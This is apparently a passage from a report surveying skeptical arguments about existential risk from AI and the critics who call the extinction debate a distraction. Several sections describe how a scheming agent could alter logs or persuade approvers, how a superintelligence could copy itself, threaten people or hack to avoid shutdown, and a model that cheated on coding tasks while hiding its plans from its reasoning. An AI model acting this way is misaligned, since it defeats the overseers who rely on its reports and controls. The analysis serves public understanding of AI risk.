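Some skeptics expect companies, courts, regulators and security engineers to limit the damage from faulty AI systems even if alignment stays imperfect, just as they limit the damage from faulty aircraft and dishonest employees. These skeptics can accept most of Carlsmith's premises and still deny that power-seeking by some systems would grow until people permanently lost control.

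### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed this view in the most detail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and they think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They do not use "normal" to mean harmless or predictable, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that chatbots' effects on some users' mental health took most observers by surprise.

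Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A program that could run a bank well has no power over the bank until somebody gives it access to the accounts. They think people can keep improving AI's capability while deciding how much power to give it.

They also argue that AI will change society slowly, because a new capability has to pass through several stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, uses software as an example:

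1. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models.
2. Companies build a product with it, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adopters learn what the product is good for, and some people create simple apps of their own.
4. Society adapts more deeply, perhaps until everybody uses highly personalised software.

Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the others. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis. Errors like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly. Adoption can be slow even where safety is not the obstacle. Factories gained little from electricity for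 nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that people use AI less than the popular adoption figures suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

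This makes a sudden transformation of the whole economy unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a catastrophe, because an AI system can be dangerous before hospitals and law firms adopt it. The companies that build the most capable systems are also the first to use them, often before anyone else has access. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adapt.

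In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make today's judgements about AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system can't remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. Their argument, like Pinker's point about experiments, is more convincing for drug trials than for hacking. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

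### Control without alignment

Separately from their case on the economy, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Engineers already have many of the tools, including monitoring, fail-safes and limiting each program to the access it needs. After the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, the authorities introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading.

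Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. It gives the agent access to one account, limits payments to $10,000 a day, requires an employee to approve each new payee, and keeps a log that the agent cannot edit. Even if the agent has a bad goal that nobody knew about in advance, the company loses at most $10,000 a day until someone notices.

This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety is not a property of a model. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, compares trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A model that writes a polite email asking customers to update their details can't distinguish a bank's request from a fraudster's. An email filter with access to the sender's address and the link has a much better chance of doing so.

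Narayanan and Kapoor expect an AI system to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential ones. People treat new employees this way, and it would catch most ordinary faults, but not a scheming system that was waiting for a consequential task. The limits around the system would then have to withstand its attempts to get around them. In the invoice example, an agent good enough at hacking could alter the log, and one good enough at persuasion could talk the employee into approving a false payee. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a company's limits on its agents can fail in practice.

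How persuasive AI can become therefore matters a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so the prediction about persuasion may still hold as worded. But the result makes it harder to rely on an employee's approval as a safeguard.

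### Resilience or non-proliferation

In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which sets out what governments should do. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who was convinced by their account of the economy but not by their account of the risks. Thompson thought AI's dangers might justify stopping companies from selling some products.

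They prefer resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it, over non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Non-proliferation has been somewhat enforceable for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent scarce ingredient, since the main techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To enforce non-proliferation, governments would have to license new models, restrict downloadable ones, and perhaps control where researchers may travel. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat these controls.

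Their main precedent is computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems being tested, and software became safer. Against biological weapons, these skeptics recommend measures such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. Bengio and colleagues also report ways AI could strengthen defences, from detecting outbreaks early to rewriting old, vulnerable computer code.

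Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a smooth transition. They note that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the internet's early years, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. They also call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. These points make it harder to infer that the risk is low, because resilience protects people only if somebody funds and builds it.

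Resilience also works better against misuse than against a permanent loss of control. A hospital can restore its records after an attack and fix the flaw, but a society that has permanently lost control of AI can't learn from the experience. Some of the same measures would still help, since a laboratory that refuses suspicious DNA orders would hinder a rogue AI system as well as a terrorist.

### What they agreed with the authors of "AI 2027"

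In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three authors of "AI 2027": Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agreed on eleven points, including these:

- AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which they define as systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper.
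- If strong AGI arrives within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all.
- Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Present AI systems should not have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.
- Developers should be open about their safety measures, and independent auditors should check them.
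- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

They also agreed that AI systems might soon match experts on nearly every existing benchmark, including ARC-AGI-3, and still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. The record scores of September 2026 therefore don't count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, however, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in a form that software can check. The prediction has failed only in part, because some of the other manuscripts may contain errors and mathematics doesn't require a laboratory.

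The two groups still disagree about when strong AGI will come and what will happen then. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. They expect other methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need a long period of learning from use in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They agree that if strong AGI came within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Their reassurance therefore depends partly on a forecast about capability, although they say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve.

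### Law and property among many AI systems

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is more willing to consider a world in which machines do most of the work. He has argued since a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that no single AI system is likely to suddenly become far more capable than all the others. He expects that many companies will build AI systems, that customers will drop the ones that behave badly, and that any system that tries to seize power will face rivals of similar ability.

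Hanson (2009) says in *Prefer Law to Values* that it matters more for future machines to obey the law than to share human values. A pensioner already relies on the law, not on shared values, to protect her savings from the younger, stronger people in her town. Those people uphold the law partly because it protects their own property from one another. If AI systems use the same courts and contracts as people, robbing humans would undermine the institutions that keep peace among the AI systems.

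This argument gives AI systems a selfish reason to leave people alone, so it doesn't depend on alignment. Its weakness is that a group can respect property among its own members while taking it from outsiders. European settlers in North America used courts to enforce land titles among themselves while taking land from indigenous peoples. Hanson's protection works only if AI systems find it hard to separate the rules that protect humans from the rules that protect AI systems from one another. That is plausible while people own the companies and write the laws, but less so if machines one day negotiate, enforce and revise most contracts.

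Hanson also tends to think of advanced AI as humanity's descendants, and says much of the fear of AI is fear of how different future generations will be. He might see some futures that others would call existential catastrophes as ordinary, though very rapid, change. Part of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk is about which outcomes are bad, and evidence about AI's abilities can't settle that.

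### A superintelligence that can do anything

In his 2026 essay *2023*, about views he formed three years earlier, Dean Ball expects AI to matter at least as much as most earlier general-purpose technologies. He rejects the idea that one system's mere existence could transform the world at once, before people had any influence over the result. He complains that many people in AI safety defend claims about what a superintelligence could do by pointing out that it would be a superintelligence.

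Ball's complaint is fair when someone credits a superintelligence with a specific feat, such as designing a new weapon without experiments, but can't explain how it would do it. The complaint applies less to Carlsmith, whose argument doesn't need a superintelligence. Ball also opposes handing the future over to AI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026).

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, makes a related argument in *The Myth of AGI*. He disputes the assumption that superior calculation would bring unlimited physical power, and he objects to attributing human desires such as self-preservation to machines. A computer that needed more electricity would depend on people to build power stations and repair cables. Mueller is right that this dependence is a serious obstacle today. But an AI system could pay people to do such work or deceive them about its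 purpose, and companies are trying to automate more of this work.

### Other dangers that AI might reduce

In July 2026, the magazine Persuasion published a reply to Andrea Miotti's earlier call in its pages for a treaty to ban superintelligence. The reply argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Someone might use AI to design a deadly virus, but others could use it to develop a vaccine, perhaps a universal one. AI could also help deflect an asteroid, limit climate change or prevent a collapse of food supplies.

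These benefits are reasons to build AI, and they count against a permanent ban, but they don't lower the chance that AI itself causes a catastrophe. They are also a weaker argument against a delay. Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over a century, or roughly 0.17% over five years. Even if AI could remove that danger, a five-year delay would be worth it on this comparison alone if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 0.17 percentage points.

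The reply also claims that AI has become easier to understand, because users can read a chatbot's reasoning before it answers. But the OpenAI model that cheated on programming tasks learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning, so users can't rely on the reasoning to reveal a model's plans.

Stephen Casper, who is about to join the Harvard Kennedy School as a professor of public policy, doubts that a rogue superintelligence will kill everyone, but he supports a pause. In a 2026 interview with Shapira, he gave a p(doom) of 5–10%, which he said makes him a "total doomer" in some rooms and one of the most optimistic people in others. By this report's definitions, he counts as concerned because he thinks a risk of that size should outweigh most other considerations.

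Casper worries more about a few companies using extremely powerful AI while the public becomes weaker than about a robot takeover. He therefore opposes research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because those goals may be the problem. He does work on safeguards for downloadable models, which must hold up even when someone deliberately retrains the model on harmful data. He said that if researchers made these safeguards about ten times as robust, he might leave technical work and concentrate on governance. Someone can consistently doubt a robot takeover, as he does, and still object to leaving AI companies alone.

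### Checkpoints on the way to catastrophe

Many people make a simpler argument, that humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". In 2016, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice that computers were trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

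1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after development had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building the system, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

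Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoints that come after the creation of a superintelligence unconvincing:

| Checkpoint | Why it might stop the danger | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and the economy | The system needs people to supply energy and chips | It could make money on financial markets and manipulate people |
| Weapons | Governments can refuse it access | It could gain access by hacking |
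| Shutdown | People can turn it off | It could make copies, threaten people, or become part of systems they can't do without |

These replies follow from the definition of superintelligence, and Ball would object that they rely too heavily on it. The later checkpoints may be quite useful against systems that are dangerous but not superhuman at everything, which is a good reason to maintain them.

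Swoboda and colleagues think the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence, is more promising. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and everyone able to build it would have to hold back. AI models have sometimes gained new abilities unexpectedly, and researchers still understand little of how the models work. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, no leading company joined. The record since then is more mixed. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents attacked other organisations' systems.

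Having many checkpoints is reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there are five, and each has a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the danger is invisible until it is too late, so no checkpoint stops it. The chance of total failure rises to about 11%. Adding more checkpoints of the same kind cannot bring it below 10%, so tests that reveal hidden dangers would help much more.

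### Human frailty

Another popular argument is that the real danger lies in people. They believe hype, give careless instructions, ignore warnings and sometimes want to do harm. Swoboda and colleagues state it in these steps:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only through human frailty, which includes ignorance, recklessness and malice.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
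3. They can therefore reduce existential risk from AI in this way.
4. There are other good reasons to reduce these frailties.
5. If reducing them is worthwhile anyway and also lowers the existential risk, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.
6. There is therefore little need to spend much on such scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that better regulation and more careful development would prevent many serious harms. But they doubt the first premise, because researchers working separately might each act sensibly and their combined results could still be dangerous. A defender can answer that failing to foresee the combination was also a human frailty, but then every technological disaster comes from human frailty, and the premise doesn't help identify what to fix.

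The fifth premise is weaker still. Airline pilots should be careful, but investigators also study how particular crashes happen to learn which mistakes matter. Similarly, somebody has to study how a loss of control over AI could happen to find out which human errors could lead to it. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may not be able to overcome their frailties well enough, and that humanity might have only one chance with a superintelligence. The argument is a good case for stronger institutions, but it doesn't show how large the risk is if they stay as they are.

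### How people could lose control without a takeover

Institutions can also hand over control to AI because keeping people involved is expensive. Suppose an insurance company uses AI to settle claims, and it costs $5 to have an employee check each decision. Without the checks, mistakes cost the company an average of $2 per claim and its customers $8. The checks would prevent $10 of losses for $5, but the company saves $3 per claim by dropping them, and a competitor that keeps them will have higher costs.

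Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer for cases like this. A law that makes the company pay for its customers' losses gives it a reason to bring the checks back. Such liability is one reason doctors don't simply delegate their decisions to chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. But liability works best when someone can see the harm, put a price on it and sue. No court could make governments competing for military advantage pay for the harm they cause, and nobody could sue after humanity had permanently lost control.

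Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between two quantities,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for people's ability to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever AI's capabilities grow faster than control does, even if control is improving. Suppose an agency's AI systems make 1,000 decisions a day and its staff check 100. A few years later the systems make 100,000 and the staff check 1,000. The staff are doing ten times as much checking, but the number of unchecked decisions has gone from 900 to 99,000. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a widening gap doesn't by itself prove that control is inadequate, and that limited systems can create serious control problems if people deploy them widely enough.

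Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) take this possibility to its extreme in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, these institutions would lose a practical reason to respond to human wishes. Voting and property rights might remain, but people with little economic or military importance would find it harder to defend them. Change in one area could also speed up change in the others. For example, companies that hardly need workers could use their wealth to influence the law.

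This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and deceived no one, so easy alignment would provide little protection. Hanson's many competing systems would not necessarily prevent it either, because competition pushes companies and governments to replace people. The later checkpoints are also less useful, since there may be no moment when a particular machine is obviously the threat.

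The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the loss would become permanent. A slow process gives people time to notice that they are losing influence and to object while they still have votes, money and the ability to strike. Democracies have broken up monopolies and introduced protections for workers after long periods in which neither seemed likely. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the workers who won those protections had the power to stop production, which automation would take away. Reversing the process therefore depends heavily on people acting before institutions stop needing them.

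## Critics who say the extinction debate is a distraction or serves the industry

Some critics think that people are already losing power to AI companies rather than to machines, and that talk of extinction helps those companies. They say it distracts from the harm AI does today, advertises the industry's products, and encourages rules that suit large firms.

### Harm today

The open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause drew a reply within three days. Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors wrote in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded, that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They listed harms that the letter had not addressed: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic text and images were spreading widely, and a few people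 were gaining a great deal of power.

Gebru and her co-authors also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that people who think of a chatbot as a mind may hold it responsible for what it does, when the responsibility belongs to the company that built it. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

Bender and Alex Hanna, the institute's director of research, gave more examples in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination and wage theft by management software. They called the extinction warnings a "maneuver" that regulators should not fall for. AI executives had met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made voluntary commitments about the most significant risks,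 but Hanna and Bender considered these commitments toothless.

In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* compared warnings of extinction from AI to a magician's sleight of hand. They wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price recounts their argument in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

The harms on these lists are serious, and a plan for controlling superintelligence would not help someone the police have wrongly arrested. But the critics also make a causal claim, that the extinction debate makes such harms harder to deal with.

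### The distraction argument, step by step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from several critics' writings:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to aim legislation at future AI.
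2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.
3. It therefore distracts from that harm.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Main objection from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
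| Executives dominate policy | They already had power and money, and executives in tobacco and energy typically played risks down |
| Companies steer debate to the future | Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, while whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping staff from reporting risks to regulators |
| Politicians legislate for the future | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

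They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one risk can increase interest in others, but they accept that there may be some distraction. Someone worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data, which could do little to prevent a loss of control.

The best reply to the distraction argument is that nobody has shown that the extinction debate causes people to neglect AI's present harms. The evidence that it hasn't distracted politicians is weaker. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, but legislators and campaigners had already spent time on it, and nobody knows what they would have done with that time otherwise. So the distraction argument lacks support, but it could still be true of some legislatures.

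### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

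Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of *immediate* harms compared with the control group.

| Study | Participants | What they rated | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
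| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May 2024 | the same | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024 | the same | Capability (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June 2024 | the same | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June 2024 | the same | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four results would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

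Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the distraction argument predicts. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level and did not reappear in the larger study a few weeks later. The headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants in every group of the last study still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

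This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But Gebru and Bender are mainly worried about regulators, journalists and funders. Unlike a survey participant, who can rate both dangers highly, a parliamentary committee has to choose which hearing to hold. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

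Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that such warnings have not led to sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

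### Warnings as advertising

When hundreds of experts and executives signed the extinction statement in May 2023, Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential and then warned of its dangers.

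A company might gain from frightening people about AI. Saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful, which can attract customers and investors. Fear can also lead to rules that keep competitors out. For example, a hypothetical $10 million licence would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half of annual revenue for one that takes in $20 million. Writing in The Conversation in June 2023, Michael Timothy Bennett noted that many of the prominent people calling for regulation had ties to established AI companies. He also noted that almost everything needed to build ChatGPT was in published research and that competitors had already replicated it.

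In GZERO Media in September 2026, the political scientist Ian Bremmer suggested another possible motive, which was that a slower pace might suit AI companies because they were struggling to finance and build enough data centres.

These explanations are plausible, but together they fit almost anything a company might do. Critics can read a boast about its next model as an attempt to attract investors, and a request to slow down as a sign that it is short of data centres. A warning is better evidence of motive when it requires a sacrifice that a dishonest speaker would not want to make.

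### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account.

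Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more than 100 million people or accounts viewed Coxon's post within days. Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped, because a majority of Americans had turned against new data centres earlier in 2026. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more people hear it. This can happen with both true and false claims, so Coxon's larger audience is no reason to find him more credible than Leike.

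Commentators disagreed about the reasons for the industry's warnings. The technology critic Paris Marx advised readers to treat them with caution rather than assume that they came from "the most trustworthy narrators". Bremmer thought AI leaders were exaggerating real risks, some strategically and some without realising it. Bender complained in Prospect about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", because interviewers treated industry insiders as the authorities and ignored critics. The newsletter Big Technology wrote that "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." It rejected the theory that they were marketing because the warnings could lead to pauses just when the companies needed growth to justify their valuations.

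### What the warnings cost

Coxon gave up money by leaving when he did. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reported that he still held shares in OpenAI. It is unclear whether those shares gave him a motive, because a warning that OpenAI is close to superintelligence might attract investors, while an accusation of recklessness might drive them away. Big Technology also noted that whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

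The companies' own behaviour is harder to interpret. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development and Altman agreed. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because the safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment", Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety*. Postponing one of the largest share sales in history looks like a real sacrifice.

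However, OpenAI's finance chief had told staff in August that it "will be a public company in 2027", though she left an earlier date open. According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, OpenAI had also raised $122 billion in March, so it didn't urgently need the money. With his announcement, Altman may have given up little that the company was still counting on.

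Anthropic took a clearer risk. Its chief executive was telling possible investors that its main product should improve more slowly while the company was still preparing a share sale that Bloomberg said might exceed SpaceX's record of $86.2 billion. Politicians were already calling for pauses and new laws. But a joint slowdown would hurt Anthropic less than stopping alone, since its rivals could not use the time to overtake it.

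A warning about AI is stronger evidence of sincerity when the speaker loses money by giving it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI researcher privately believes in the danger, and that a believer would speak out 80% of the time. If warnings are free publicity, someone who doesn't believe in the danger might speak out 40% of the time. Hearing a warning then raises the chance that the speaker is sincere from 20% to 33%. If speaking out means losing valuable shares, perhaps only 5% of non-believers would do it, and the same warning raises the chance to 80%.

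By this standard, Coxon's resignation is fairly strong evidence that he meant what he wrote, and the executives' statements are weaker evidence that they meant what they said. Neither calculation shows how likely the speaker is to be right.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) proposed a stricter test of industry leaders' sincerity. It argued that if they really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. Coxon gave an answer in his thread, most of which appears in translation in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they therefore have to get there first. This is a coherent reason for a frightened person to keep building AI, but it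 is also convenient for anyone with shares in the company, so outsiders should check it.

### Motive, attention and probability

Suppose a company that sells smoke alarms warns a landlord that his wiring is dangerous. He has good reason to get a second opinion from an electrician with nothing to sell, but the company's interest in frightening him does not make the wiring safer. If the warning raised his estimate of the fire risk, discovering the motive should move that estimate back towards its earlier level, not to zero.

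In the debate over existential risk from AI, too, a speaker's motive has no direct bearing on whether future systems will be capable, have dangerous goals or escape control. It matters only to people who rely on that speaker's word. Carlsmith's argument, for instance, would be no weaker if an AI company had paid him to write it, because readers can check the steps.

The attention a danger receives doesn't change its probability, and some critics argue about the two separately. Thorstad has written that the focus on existential risk distracts from present harms, but his objections to arguments about power-seeking and rapid self-improvement don't depend on that claim. Deciding how much attention a danger deserves also requires some estimate of how likely it is.

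Price makes a related complaint about the *Nature* editorial. He thinks people handling novel risks should expect attacks on the character of those who give warnings, and should ignore such attacks unless they affect the credibility of the advice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned the night before its 1986 launch that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail. Managers, who had their own interest in keeping to the schedule, overruled them, and seven people died.

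Claims from people with a stake in the debate still deserve less weight, whichever side they take. When an AI executive gives a probability of extinction without reasons, outsiders have little to check, so they should give it less weight than the same figure from somebody with nothing to sell. Reassurance from the industry calls for the same caution. Nick Clegg, for example, was president of global affairs at Meta, which also sells AI products, when he argued that present problems with AI deserved full attention. Critics of the distraction argument can have a stake too. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

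Attention is also limited, although the experiments found no sign that headlines about extinction use it up. A regulator with ten investigators can't assign all ten to both discriminatory hiring software and tests for dangerous capabilities. Some measures would help with both problems. Gebru and her co-authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media. Laws that make companies document their systems would give inspectors useful information about both bias and dangerous capabilities. Other measures, such as compensation for artists or limits on the size of training runs, mainly serve one side's concerns, and their supporters will have to compete for the same money, staff and legislative time.

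## Who has to prove what

A reader who sets motives aside and looks only at the arguments still has to decide which side must prove its case, and what to believe if neither does. People in this debate appeal to four different rules, often without saying which one they mean:

1. Whoever makes a claim must give reasons for it.
2. Whoever predicts something that rarely or never happens needs stronger evidence than usual.
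3. Whoever would cause the greater loss by being wrong must be more certain.
4. Whoever builds a hazardous product must show that it is safe.

Suppose a hiker finds an unfamiliar mushroom. If she says it is deadly, she needs more than a vague feeling to support the claim, since few species are deadly. But she would be foolish to eat it just because nobody has proved it poisonous, since a snack isn't worth risking her life. If she runs a restaurant, she has to identify the mushroom before serving it, and her customers don't have to prove that it is poisonous.

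Skeptics mostly appeal to the rules about claims and rare events, which concern what to believe, while people worried about AI risk mostly appeal to the rules about losses and products, which concern what to do. Because these are different questions, each side can be right that the other has not met its burden of proof.

### Chains of reasoning, models and bets

Pinker applies the rule about claims strictly. In an email that the economist Tyler Cowen quoted in his blog post *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker complained that people who worry about AI add one dubious assumption to another until the argument "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals". Cowen wrote that his own view was close to this. In a remark quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios depend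 on a long series of ifs and that the disaster would be prevented if any one of them failed.

Doubtful steps weaken an argument, but a weak argument isn't evidence for the opposite conclusion. If a detective's case against the butler depends on six doubtful inferences, she hasn't shown that he is guilty or that he is innocent.

Cowen has asked for something more definite than essays on how the world is supposed to end. He said on the podcast EconTalk that he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model", according to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*. He pointed out that fears about COVID and climate change come with many models, some of which include data. Among the replies, one pointed to Carlsmith's six premises, and another said that any mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge" and that numbers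 based on almost nothing are worse than no numbers.

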